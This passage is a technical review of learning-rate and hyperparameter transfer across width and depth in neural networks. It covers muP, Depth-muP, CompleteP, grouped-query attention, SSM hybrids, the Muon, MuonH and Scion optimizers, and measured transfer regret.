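Transformers with $\alpha = 0$ avoid this exponential growth because a normalisation layer (LayerNorm) rescales the input of each block to a fixed size. Each block then adds an output of roughly the same size, so the stream grows as $\sqrt{L}$. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* argues that normalisation can hide the problem at practical depths. In its experiments without LayerNorm, training under SP became unstable, while networks with $\alpha = 1$ still trained well at 256 blocks.

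### The learning rate that goes with each exponent

The changes made by training do not cancel in this way. The gradient that reaches one block is nearly the same as the gradient that reaches the next, so the blocks all push the residual stream in similar directions, and $L$ changes add up to $L$ times the size of one. Suppose a hidden layer has the Adam learning rate that muP prescribes for its width, multiplied by some factor $s$ that depends on depth. A step then changes each block's output by an amount proportional to $s$, and the residual stream by

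$$L \times L^{-\alpha} \times s = L^{1-\alpha}\,s$$

To keep this total constant, $s$ has to be proportional to $L^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 0$ this gives a learning rate proportional to $1/L$, the same dependence on depth that Hayou found after one step in linear networks. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the rate falls as $1/\sqrt{L}$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it doesn't depend on depth at all. (One sentence in Dey and colleagues' paper prints the inverse power, $L^{1-\alpha}$, but their table of rules and their derivation both give $L^{\alpha-1}$.)

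The table compares an example proxy with 4 blocks to a target with 64. Its last two rows show how much larger or smaller each total is in the target.

| | muP alone, $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on block outputs | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Hidden learning rate under Adam | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Sum of random initial contributions | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Sum of changes from one training step | 16 | 1 | 1 |

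Plain gradient descent needs a different learning rate because the multiplier also shrinks the gradients inside the block, and its updates don't normalize them. It has to scale as $L^{2\alpha-1}$, which is constant at $\alpha = 0.5$ and proportional to $L$ at $\alpha = 1$.

### The case for an exponent of 0.5

Every exponent from 0.5 to 1 keeps both sums bounded, so stability doesn't determine which to use. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, chose 0.5 by adding a requirement they call feature diversity. They compare the residual stream at two points separated by a small fraction $\delta$ of the network's depth. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the difference is proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$, because the random contributions of the blocks in between add up like the steps of a random walk. At larger exponents, those random contributions fade away as the network deepens. The learned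 contributions remain, and because they are similar in neighbouring blocks, the difference is proportional to $\delta$. For points 1% of the depth apart, the two differences are 0.1 and 0.01, up to constants. The researchers argue that larger exponents waste parameters, because neighbouring blocks then do nearly the same thing.

Depth-muP scales block outputs by $1/\sqrt{L}$ ($\alpha = 0.5$) and makes the Adam learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{L}$. It was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, using networks with one weight matrix per block. The best base learning rate stayed near 0.001 from 64 blocks to 1,024, and the training loss kept improving with depth. Scaling the block outputs the same way but keeping the learning rate constant made the best rate shift a lot. At $\alpha = 1$, the best base rate rose with depth, and the losses were worse than under Depth-muP.

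Other work on similar networks supports the $1/\sqrt{L}$ multiplier. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, found consistent transfer across width and depth for several architectures and datasets. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) reports that, in residual networks without nonlinear functions, the learning rate transfers with this multiplier but not without one.

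Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, proved that training under Depth-muP approaches a definite limit as first the width and then the depth go to infinity. The proof was difficult because backpropagation, which computes the gradients, reuses each block's weights from the forward pass, so the gradients depend on the activations in a complicated way. Yao and colleagues showed that during training this dependence adds a term of order $1/L^2$ per block, compared with $1/L$ for the ordinary update, so the total of these terms over $L$ blocks vanishes as $L$ grows. Their proof covers one-matrix blocks, plain gradient descent on one example at a time, and a fixed number of steps.

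An infinite-depth limit in which features change doesn't guarantee transfer. Yang and colleagues point out that many parametrisations have such a limit, including $\alpha = 1$, whose best learning rate drifted in their tests. Transfer doesn't guarantee a good network either. When they applied the nonlinear function before the weight matrix instead of after it, the best rate still transferred, but adding blocks beyond the eighth brought no improvement. They attribute this to a lack of diversity between blocks.

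### Two matrices in one block

Transformer blocks are more complicated than the ones in these experiments. A feedforward layer, for example, has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Dey and colleagues show why this matters with a toy network of width 1, whose blocks contain two weights:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}\, w_2 w_1 h_\ell$$

A training step changes the weights by $\Delta w_1$ and $\Delta w_2$. For a given input, the block's contribution to the residual stream changes by

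$$L^{-\alpha}\left(w_2\,\Delta w_1 + w_1\,\Delta w_2 + \Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\right)h_\ell$$

Under the learning-rate rule, both weight changes have size $L^{\alpha-1}$. The linear part of the update consists of the terms that contain only one weight change, which have size $L^{-\alpha} \times L^{\alpha-1} = L^{-1}$. The nonlinear part is the term with the product $\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2$, which has size $L^{-\alpha} \times L^{2(\alpha-1)} = L^{\alpha-2}$. The nonlinear part is therefore $L^{\alpha-1}$ times the size of the linear part, which makes it smaller when $\alpha < 1$.

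At $\alpha = 0.5$ this factor is $1/\sqrt{L}$. If we ignore constants, the nonlinear part is half as large as the linear part at 4 blocks, an eighth as large at 64, and about 3% as large at 1,024. The two parts keep the same proportion at every depth only at $\alpha = 1$.

When the nonlinear part vanishes, each block responds to changes in its weights as a linear model would, which is lazy training within the block. The network as a whole can still learn features, because changes in one block multiply changes in another. Dey and colleagues require that no layer become lazy with respect to any of the weights that feed into it. They call this complete feature learning, and CompleteP is named after it. They argue that the best learning rate for a shallow network reflects both the linear and nonlinear parts of the update, so it should not stay the best in a deep network where only the linear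 part is left.

Yang and colleagues had already found this defect in Depth-muP and concluded that true depth transfer was impossible for such blocks. They trained networks with two matrices per block and mapped the loss against the learning rate and the block multiplier. With 2 blocks, doubling the learning rate and dividing the multiplier by 4 left the loss about the same, as we would expect if the product of the two weight changes mattered most. With 1,024 blocks, halving the multiplier was enough to offset the doubled learning rate, as we would expect if the changes added up. A scaling rule for one learning rate and one multiplier can shift this map but can't change how the two settings trade off, so the good settings of a shallow network can't all become good settings of a deep one.

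The argument also covers giving each matrix in the block its own learning rate. For the product to remain significant at great depth, at least one matrix has to change by as much as its initial size. Changes that large make the network unstable if the multiplier is larger than about $1/L$. If the multiplier is $1/L$ or smaller, the network is stable but loses feature diversity. The impossibility argument therefore holds only if feature diversity is required. CompleteP gives up feature diversity to keep the nonlinear part of the update.

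Neither requirement follows from transfer itself. According to Yang and colleagues, a block with one matrix followed by a nonlinear function also becomes linear in its weight changes at $\alpha = 0.5$, yet the best learning rate transferred well in their networks of this type, so laziness inside blocks doesn't always prevent transfer. The evidence for feature diversity comes mostly from small image classifiers with one-matrix blocks and may not carry over to transformers.

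Yang and colleagues ran one larger test on transformers, with about 4 billion tokens of web text per model. At the end of training, the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, in line with Depth-muP. But in the middle of training it hardly depended on depth, and early on the deeper models did worse than the shallower ones. They concluded that the $1/\sqrt{L}$ rule could be useful for transformers but might break with changes as simple as a different training length. They suggested measuring how the best rate changes with size as a more robust alternative.

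Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan analysed transformers directly in *Infinite Limits of Multi-Head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) and instead favoured $\alpha = 1$, because it keeps the updates inside the attention layers from becoming negligible as depth grows.

### Transfer from 2 to 128 blocks

Dey and colleagues compared the exponents on language models of width 256 with between 2 and 128 blocks, using 2 blocks as the base depth. They trained every model on 300 million tokens with AdamW and no weight decay. At $\alpha = 1$, the best base learning rate was nearly the same at every depth, about 0.004, and the best scale for the initial weights also stayed the same. With no correction for depth, or with $\alpha = 0.5$, both changed with depth. CompleteP was also the only parametrisation under which deeper models consistently reached a lower loss with the settings tuned at 2 blocks.

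The direction of the drift at $\alpha = 0.5$ fits the toy calculation. Deeper models needed higher base learning rates, and they only began to reach lower losses than shallower ones at a rate of about 0.016. The product of two weight changes grows faster with the learning rate than the linear part does, so a higher rate partly restores the product, which the exponent of 0.5 suppresses.

These runs were short, since 300 million tokens is about 11 tokens per parameter (TPP), counting embeddings, for the 2-block model and only 2.4 for the 128-block model. The team therefore ran a second comparison at 20 TPP, a common recommendation for compute-optimal training. The curves were much flatter, so a poorly chosen base rate raised the loss less. CompleteP still reached lower losses than the alternatives when all used the base rate tuned at 2 blocks.

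Dey and colleagues attribute the flatter curves to the higher TPP, but in the 20-TPP runs they also increased the batch size with compute and set the weight decay for each run. Any of these three changes could have made the models less sensitive to the learning rate. Flat curves also make it harder to locate the best rate precisely, so the 20-TPP runs are a weaker test of whether it moves. The theory behind CompleteP assumes that the number of tokens stays fixed as the model grows, so its success at 20 TPP is an empirical finding, not a prediction of the theory.

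The lower losses also don't show that $\alpha = 1$ makes a better network when each model uses its own best learning rate, because some of the 128-block model's disadvantage at $\alpha = 0.5$ comes from using the rate tuned at 2 blocks. The distinction between transferred and separately tuned learning rates also matters for the paper's comparison of wide and deep transformers.

### LayerNorm, biases, weight decay and epsilon

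The rules so far cover only the weight matrices and block outputs. Dey and colleagues add rules for the other parts of a modern transformer and for two more settings of AdamW. In the table, $r_n$ is the target's width divided by the proxy's, and $r_L$ is the same ratio for depth. The last two columns give the factors for scaling from width 256 and 4 blocks to width 2,048 and 64 blocks.

| Setting | Factor | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
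|---|---|---|---|
| Block output multiplier | $r_L^{-\alpha}$ | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | $r_L^{\alpha-1}/r_n$ | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| Learning rate, biases and LayerNorm in blocks | $r_L^{\alpha-1}$ | 1/4 | 1 |
| Weight decay, hidden weights | $r_n$ | 8 | 8 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$, inside blocks | $r_L^{-\alpha}/r_n$ | 1/32 | 1/128 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$, embedding and output | $1/r_n$ | 1/8 | 1/8 |

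The learning rate for biases and LayerNorm gains has no width factor, as in muP. But every block has its own set of these parameters, and their effects add up over depth like those of the weight matrices, so they need the same depth factor. Earlier versions of the $\alpha = 0.5$ rules omitted this factor. Dey and colleagues ran a coordinate check on those versions and found that training was not stable as depth increased. Adding the factor fixed the problem. At $\alpha = 1$ the factor is 1, so omitting it makes no difference.

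The weight decay rule depends on how the software defines weight decay. Many implementations multiply it by the learning rate, so each step removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of each weight. (In the earlier formula for AdamW, $\lambda$ stood for this whole fraction.) Since muP makes the hidden learning rate $\eta$ fall as $1/n$, the fraction would shrink with width unless $\lambda$ grew in proportion to $n$. Depth requires no further correction to $\lambda$.

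Adam's $\epsilon$ should be small compared with the gradients. The gradients of hidden weights shrink as $1/n$ because of muP's output layer, and by a further $L^{-\alpha}$ because of the block multiplier. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, they become 128 times smaller. If $\epsilon$ stayed the same, it could dominate the denominator, and the weights would barely move. Scaling $\epsilon$ let Dey and colleagues reach a competitive loss with a wider range of base values. They note, though, that any sufficiently small $\epsilon$ works in practice, and their own runs used $10^{-16}$. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* identified errors in their paper and code, including in the $\epsilon$ rule for the embedding and output layers. Dey and colleagues have since corrected these errors, so anyone copying the rules should use the current version of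 both.

### A joint condition for width and depth

The spectral condition for width says that a hidden layer's initial weights and its updates should both have a spectral norm that doesn't depend on $n$. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* extends this to depth. For a block with two square matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and an output multiplier $m$, the condition on updates is

$$m\,\lVert \Delta W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert \;\propto\; m\,\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_1\rVert \;\propto\; m\,\lVert \Delta W_2\rVert\,\lVert \Delta W_1\rVert \;\propto\; \frac{1}{L}$$

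These are the same three kinds of change as in the toy network. The condition makes each as large as possible while keeping the sum over $L$ blocks bounded, which extends muP's maximal-update requirement to all three.

The rule for the initial weights then follows by algebra. Multiplying the two expressions that contain a single update gives $1/L^2$, and dividing the result by the expression that contains both updates leaves

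$$m\,\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert \propto \frac{1}{L}$$

Under muP, the initial matrices have constant norms, so $m$ must be proportional to $1/L$, which means $\alpha = 1$. The updates must then have constant norms too, just as in the width-only condition. With Adam and most other modern optimizers, the learning rate therefore doesn't need to change with depth, and the depth rule is muP with an extra multiplier of $1/L$ on each block. The same result holds for blocks with three or more matrices, as long as the number of matrices per block stays fixed as the network deepens.

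A block with a single matrix has no product of updates to preserve, so the condition requires only that $m\lVert\Delta W\rVert$ be proportional to $1/L$ and that $m\lVert W\rVert$ be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{L}$. Both $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ satisfy this, so Yang and colleagues justify 0.5 in such networks by also requiring feature diversity. Chizat chose $\alpha = 1$ in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) because each block's weights then change by a constant amount as depth grows, while at 0.5 those changes shrink as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

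For transformers, *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* and Dey and colleagues derive the same exponent differently. The spectral derivation uses networks without nonlinear functions and requires the largest stable updates, whereas Dey and colleagues require that no layer's response to its weights become linear.

The spectral paper's experiments with GPT-2-style transformers also agree with CompleteP, although they mostly used Muon and related optimizers. The best base learning rate stayed nearly constant with depth at $\alpha = 1$ and shifted at $\alpha = 0.5$. Adding another matrix to the end of every attention and feedforward layer did not change this result, as the theory predicts. The theory describes linear networks of infinite width and depth, so it does not guarantee exact transfer between real models or the lowest loss when each model uses its own best learning rate.

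## Do the rules extend to other architectures and optimizers?

The derivations of muP and CompleteP mostly assume that a network's hidden layers are similar and that its optimizer is Adam or plain gradient descent. Many current models break one of these assumptions. Some researchers have looked for a single rule that covers many architectures, while others have corrected muP for one component or optimizer at a time.

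### One update budget for the whole network

muP limits the change in each layer's activations separately. In a residual network, the changes pile up along the residual stream, so later layers move more than earlier ones, and no single learning rate gives every layer the same change. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures*, therefore fix the average over the network. If $S_\ell$ is the mean squared change in layer $\ell$'s outputs (before the nonlinear function) after one step of gradient descent, their criterion is

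$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_\ell = 1$$

This criterion is the same as muP's condition when all layers are alike, and weaker otherwise. A 100-layer network would satisfy it if 99 layers didn't change at all and the last had $S_\ell = 100$, so the criterion doesn't guarantee that every layer learns.

The learning rate that satisfies the criterion falls with depth as $L^{-3/2}$. Jelassi, Hanin and colleagues had already found this exponent for fully connected ReLU networks in *Depth Dependence of μP Learning Rates in ReLU MLPs* (2023). They looked for the largest rate at which the mean squared change stays bounded as width and depth grow, and found that it depends on width only in the first and last layers.

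A rough calculation shows where the 3/2 comes from in a network without residual connections. The weight updates in all $L$ layers change an activation in similar directions, which gives a factor of $L$. Each change passes through a product of random matrices, and the gradient that produced it came back through the same product. Longer products stretch some directions much more than others, so the typical size of a change grows as the square root of the number of layers it crosses. $L$ changes of size $\sqrt{L}$ add up to $L^{3/2}$. Hayou's best learning rate for linear networks falls only as $1/L$ because it depends on the network's output. The output sums over all the units of the last layer, which averages out the uneven stretching.

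Zhang and colleagues derived the same exponent for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and for residual networks whose initial branch weights shrink as the number of blocks grows. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this result to transformers in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*. They count each plain layer and each residual addition as one unit of depth, so a transformer block counts as two. The layers inside a branch affect only the constant in front of $L^{-3/2}$.

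To test the exponent, Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers of many depths with plain gradient descent and recorded the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss after one epoch (one pass through the data). Across three architectures and three datasets, the fitted exponents ranged from −1.18 to −1.57 and averaged −1.38. For a network four times as deep, the rate should be divided by 8 under the theoretical exponent of −3/2 and by 6.8 under the average fit. They also transferred a learning rate from one depth to others in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The transferred rate differed from the separately tuned optimum by a typical factor of 2.1 when left unchanged and 1.14 when rescaled by $L^{-3/2}$.

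The exponent depends on the training setup. Switching to Adam changed it from −1.34 to −1.21 in convolutional networks and from −1.44 to −1.27 in residual networks. Adding batch normalisation to the residual networks moved it to −1.70. (Wu and colleagues describe this as closer to the predicted −1.5, but −1.44 was closer.)

None of these experiments used language models. For a transformer with no multiplier on its blocks, the argument that led to CompleteP gives a learning rate proportional to $1/L$, and the exponents measured with Adam lie between −1 and −1.5. The $L^{-3/2}$ rule can't be combined with CompleteP, whose $1/L$ multiplier already removes the learning rate's dependence on depth. A developer who used both when going from 4 blocks to 64 would set the learning rate 64 times too low.

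### Grouped-query attention

Developers usually apply muP by scaling every hidden matrix with one number, the ratio of the target's width to the proxy's, though a parametrisation called HeteroP gives each module its own ratio. Using a single ratio assumes that all the matrices grow in proportion, which is often false. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a common exception. Attention layers split their queries, keys and values into heads that work in parallel, and in GQA $r$ query heads share each key and value head, which saves memory. Llama 3 8B uses $r = 4$.

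The trained key matrix then has $n$ inputs but only $n/r$ outputs, which the model copies $r$ times. The full $n \times n$ matrix lacks full rank, because its rows repeat. Chickering and colleagues show that muP's initial variance of $1/n$ is still right, since the average stretch of a random input doesn't depend on $r$. The learning rate does need to change. With this variance, the trained matrix has a spectral norm of about $1 + 1/\sqrt{r}$, while an aligned Adam update has a norm of about $\eta n/\sqrt{r}$. Making the two proportional gives $\eta \propto (1+\sqrt{r})/n$. Dividing by 2, so that the rule matches muP at $r = 1$, leaves

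$$\eta = \frac{1+\sqrt{r}}{2n}\,\eta_0$$

where $\eta_0$ is the base learning rate. Key and value matrices therefore need a rate 1.5 times as high as other hidden matrices at $r = 4$, and 2.2 times as high at $r = 12$. Their weight decay coefficient falls by the same factor.

Chickering and colleagues tested the rule on models of width 768 with 12 query heads and between 1 and 12 key and value heads, trained at 10 tokens per parameter. The best learning rates fell in a much narrower range than under plain muP. A check on the spectral norms of the weight updates revealed plain muP's problem, which the usual coordinate check on activations had missed.

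The evidence at 20 TPP is weaker. The team compared four 136-million-parameter proxies, with $r$ from 1 to 8, to a 1.2-billion-parameter target whose best base rate was $2^{-9}$. One proxy matched the target under plain muP, and two did under the corrected rule. The others did best at $2^{-8.5}$, about 1.4 times higher. One of these had $r = 1$, where the two rules are identical, so GQA can't explain its mismatch. The team also tested only whole powers of two on the target, so its true optimum could be closer to $2^{-8.5}$. Training became noisier with fewer key and value heads, even under the corrected rule. Chickering and colleagues suggest avoiding GQA when reliable transfer is critical.

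### Hybrids of transformers and state-space models

State-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba process text in order and store information from it in a fixed-size state. On long texts, they need less computation than attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones. Several recent language models combine SSM and attention layers. In 2024, Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues showed that the theory behind muP does not cover some of Mamba's operations, and derived separate initialisation and learning-rate rules for the SSM's parameters.

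In practice, plain muP worked better than these rules. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* compared the two approaches on a pure transformer, a pure Mamba model and five hybrids, all trained with AdamW. Under plain muP, the best base learning rate stayed at 1.0 from width 256 to 1,024 in all seven architectures. Under the SSM rules, it drifted in the six that contained SSM layers.

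The study traces much of the drift to the parameter $A$, which controls how quickly the state forgets. The SSM rules raise $A$'s learning rate in proportion to width, to compensate for gradients that are expected to shrink as width grows. AdamW already normalizes for gradient size, so this correction makes $A$ move too much. Between widths 128 and 512, the size of $A$'s updates relative to those of the feedforward layers changed by 436% under the SSM rules. Under plain muP it changed by 21%, about as much as it varied between repeated runs.

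The SSM rules didn't help under plain gradient descent either. Their derivation assumes that the state grows with the network's width, but Mamba in practice has a fixed state size and a simplified update formula. The rule for $A$ is meant to offset shrinking gradients, which did not appear in these networks. The rules may still hold in the setting where Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues derived them.

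Every parametrisation in the study failed the coordinate check on hybrids, even though the learning rate transferred well under plain muP. With GQA, plain muP passed the check, but the learning rate transferred badly. So although a coordinate check is useful for finding mistakes in an implementation, it can't replace a learning-rate sweep at two or more sizes.

Under plain muP, the best base rate also stayed at 1.0 from 4 layers to 32, although plain muP does not correct for depth. This is hard to reconcile with the drift that Dey and colleagues saw in transformers. Most of the sweeps were short and coarse enough to hide a small drift, but a rate proportional to $1/L$ would have fallen eightfold. The team also tested Nemotron-H, NVIDIA's hybrid design, for 20,000 steps at three widths and two depths. The best base rate was 1.0 each time, but the sweep covered only 1, 3 and 5, so the true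 optimum could have been lower.

### Why Muon needs a different width rule

Muon is an optimizer that averages recent gradients for each weight matrix, as Adam does, and then replaces the average with the nearest matrix that stretches every direction equally. The update to a square hidden matrix then has a spectral norm of $\eta$ at any width $n$. An Adam update has a spectral norm of about $\eta n$, so muP lowers Adam's hidden learning rate as $1/n$. Muon's rate can stay constant because the entries of its updates already shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For matrices that aren't square, Muon's rate needs a factor of $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$.

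Xu and colleagues describe both Adam and Muon as steepest descent, which chooses the update that lowers the loss fastest for a given size of step. The best update is sign descent, which Adam approximates, if we measure that size by the largest change in any single weight, and Muon's update if we measure it by the spectral norm. After rescaling these measures to work across several layers, they recover muP's $1/n$ rule for Adam.

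They also found a possible weakness in Muon. Under its norm, their upper bound on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move can grow as $\sqrt{n}$, which would make a constant learning rate less safe in very wide networks. This is a worst case that ordinary training may never approach. Muon's learning rate did fail to transfer under its own recommended scaling in the hybrid study, but the study did not isolate the cause. Xu and colleagues propose an alternative, MOGA, which avoids this growth by normalising each row or column of the update separately. In their GPT-2 and LLaMA experiments, the best peak learning rate under MOGA was nearly the same across model widths.

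### MuonH and depth

MuonH is a version of Muon that rescales every hidden matrix after each step to its initial Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). It scales each update in the same way. The learning rate then controls only how far a matrix turns in one step. Weight decay has almost no effect, because the rescaling undoes the shrinkage. On a 208-million-parameter model, MuonH without weight decay reached a loss of 2.475, against 2.479 for Muon with the best weight decay tested.

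*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* shows that MuonH's learning rate does not transfer across depth without correction, contrary to its developers' claim. MuonH controls how far each matrix turns, but the effects of all $L$ blocks still add up in the residual stream, as they do with Adam. The study therefore applies the Depth-muP rules to MuonH, scaling both the block outputs and the learning rate as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

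The researchers trained models of 8 to 24 blocks on 10.4 billion tokens each, with width equal to 128 times the depth. For each model, the table gives the best base learning rate, the loss at that rate, and the loss at the rate tuned at 8 blocks.

| Depth | Best rate, no depth rule | Loss | Loss at 0.016 | Best rate, Depth-muP | Loss | Loss at 0.014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.016 | 2.469 | 2.469 | 0.014 | 2.473 | 2.473 |
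| 12 | 0.012 | 2.308 | 2.319 | 0.016 | 2.315 | 2.316 |
| 16 | 0.010 | 2.220 | 2.288 | 0.016 | 2.225 | 2.229 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 2.166 | 2.235 | 0.016 | 2.169 | 2.171 |
| 24 | 0.008 | 2.126 | 2.196 | 0.014 | 2.132 | 2.132 |

As depth tripled, the best learning rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with Depth-muP but halved without it. When each model was trained at its own best rate, losses were slightly higher with Depth-muP at every depth (by 0.003 to 0.007 nats). Depth-muP helped only when the rate was carried over from the smallest model. At 24 blocks, the loss was then 2.132 with Depth-muP and 2.196 without it. The largest models had fewer than 3 tokens per parameter, so this comparison doesn't cover training runs of normal length.

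The drift was also smaller than the theories predict. Tripling the depth should cut the rate to a third under a $1/L$ rule and to about a fifth under $L^{-3/2}$, but the rate only halved.

The same study combined its width and depth rules with a lower rate for longer training, under the name HyperP. In a larger comparison at 50 TPP, the team tuned each method once at 8 blocks and then scaled it up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. At the top of that range, a Muon baseline would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to match MuonH with HyperP. MuonH without HyperP was 1.19 times as efficient as the baseline at 12 blocks but only 0.70 times as efficient at 24. This decline came from a badly transferred learning rate, but the curve alone could suggest that MuonH stops working at scale. The factor of 1.58 compares whole recipes. The Muon baseline had corrections for width and depth but none for training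 length, which could account for part of the gap.

HyperP also covers mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. With the number of active parameters fixed, increasing the total number of experts 32-fold lowered the best learning rate from 0.0163 to 0.0115. Splitting the active part of each layer into more and smaller experts hardly changed the best rate. Averaging the outputs of $k$ unrelated experts with equal weights shrinks the result by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. To prevent this, HyperP takes the square root of the weights the router assigns to the experts, which lowered the loss by up to 0.018 nats.

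### Complete Scion

Scion is closely related to Muon. In a typical language-model setup, it uses a Muon-style update for hidden matrices and sign descent for the embedding and output layers. The standard version shrinks the weights slightly at each step, which keeps their norms below a fixed limit. The hidden update includes the factor of $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, so the learning rate needs no further correction for width.

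Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) derived the depth rule in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* and called the combination Complete Scion. The learning rate has to scale as $L^{\alpha-1}$, as it does for Adam. Their derivation uses blocks with a single weight matrix, but they also tested the rule on full transformers.

On small GPT-style models trained on web text, the best base rate transferred across depth at both $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. When the best rates of different models differed slightly, switching between them changed the deepest model's loss by less than 0.04%. Transfer was less exact for an image classifier built only from fully connected layers, where the corresponding difference reached 6.3% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 0.6% at $\alpha = 1$. The team also varied width and depth together, from 6 blocks of width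 384 to 24 blocks of width 1,536, and again found nearly the same best rate at $\alpha = 1$, though they call that result preliminary.

The two exponents differed more in the losses they produced. When each language model used its own best rate, deeper models consistently reached a lower loss only at $\alpha = 1$, although this comparison used a single random seed. Comparing models at their best rates gives better evidence for $\alpha = 1$ than comparing them at transferred rates, where a poor result could come from the rate alone. Pot and colleagues also measured how far small networks departed from linear behaviour. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the departure shrank as $1/\sqrt{L}$, as the toy calculation with two weights per block predicts, and at $\alpha = 1$ it did not shrink.

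Experiments with matrix optimizers disagree on whether the learning rate transfers at $\alpha = 0.5$. It transferred with Scion and MuonH, but the best rate shifted in the Muon experiments of *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*. The MuonH models only tripled in depth, which may be too small a range for the growing linearity of each block to move the best rate noticeably. The MuonH study also didn't test $\alpha = 1$, so it can't show which exponent suits MuonH better.

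## How closely does the learning rate transfer in tests?

In most published tests, the best base learning rate moves a little as the model grows, even under muP or CompleteP. How much this matters depends on the regret, which is a model's loss at a given learning rate minus its loss at its own best rate. For example, if a model reaches a loss of 2.500 nats at its best rate and 2.504 at the rate tuned on a proxy, the regret is 0.004 nats.

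### Why a small error costs little

The curve of loss against learning rate is flat at its lowest point, so a small error in the rate barely changes the loss. Near that point, a parabola describes the curve well:

$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{k}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\eta}{\eta^*}\right)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the rate used, $\eta^*$ is the best rate, and $k$ is the curvature, which is larger when the U is narrower. Because of the logarithm, double the best rate and half the best rate count as equal errors. Because of the square, exceeding the best rate by 10% raises the loss only about a fiftieth as much as doubling it.

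Fong, Yu and Zhang (2026) measured this curvature in *Dobb* while preparing to test a new optimizer. Their sweeps used AdamW under SP, on GPT-2-style models with 62 to 354 million parameters. They spaced the learning rates by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and fitted parabolas with the same curvature to the losses at all four model sizes. A learning rate wrong by a factor of 1.4 raised the loss by about 0.002 nats, and one wrong by a factor of 2 raised it by about 0.009, which makes $k$ about 0.038. Further from the optimum, the measured losses departed from the parabolas.

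On a curve this flat, a noticeable shift in the best rate does little harm. Fong and colleagues estimated a best rate of 0.0042 at 62 million parameters and predicted 0.0027 at 1.56 billion. If the curvature is the same at both sizes, training the larger model at the smaller one's rate would raise the loss by only about 0.004 nats, even under SP. But the larger model was only 2.5 times as wide, and keeping the same rate across a larger increase in width can do much more harm under SP.

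In some setups, the loss is also much more sensitive to the learning rate. In the MuonH experiments without a depth rule, doubling the 24-block model's learning rate from its best value of 0.008 raised the loss by 0.070 nats, nearly eight times as much as in these sweeps.

### Lingle's sweeps

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, ran the full-size sweeps that the GPT-3 test in *Tensor Programs V* lacked. The main experiments trained transformers with 24 blocks and widths of 128, 512 and 2,048 on 33 billion tokens each. Each base learning rate tested was four times the next lower one. Under muP, the best base rate was 1/64 at all three widths. It also stayed the same with two newer activation functions, with a cosine schedule, and with batches four times larger or smaller once Lingle adjusted the rate for batch size.

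A few common design choices did break transfer. The last column of the table gives the regret at width 2,048 from using the best learning rate found at width 128.

| Setting | Best rate, width 128 | Best rate, width 2,048 | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| muP baseline | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0 |
| Trainable gain for each activation | 1/16 | 1/256 | 0.052 |
| One trainable gain per normalisation layer | 1/16 | 1/64 | 0.017 |
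| Standard attention scale | 1/256 | 1/64 | 0.030 |
| Standard weight decay | 1/256 | 1/64 | 0.033 |
| Lion optimizer | 1/1,024 | 1/256 | 0.008 |
| SP | 1/64 | 1/4,096 | 4.67 |

Lingle found that the largest muP models did better without trainable gains, so leaving them out solved the problem at no cost.

The attention result is harder to explain. All of these models had attention heads with 128 entries, so dividing the scores by $\sqrt{128}$ instead of 128 changes them by the same factor at every width, which in theory should not affect transfer. Lingle reran the smallest models with three random seeds and found that transfer still failed in 16-bit arithmetic but worked in 32-bit. The failure therefore seems to involve low precision in very narrow models.

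In the runs with standard weight decay, the decay coefficient did not grow with width, so the decay became weaker in wider models. As a workaround, Lingle suggested tuning the proxy model without weight decay and using weight decay only in the target model.

Noise alone made the learning rate appear not to transfer with Lion, an optimizer that moves every weight by the same distance at each step. With three seeds instead of one, the best rate at width 128 matched the best rate at larger widths.

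The failures under muP were also mild compared with those under SP. In SP models with trainable gains, biases and the standard attention scale, the learning rate tuned at width 128 gave a loss of 7.25 nats at width 2,048, while the best rate gave 2.57. The muP baseline had a lower loss than either, at 2.51.

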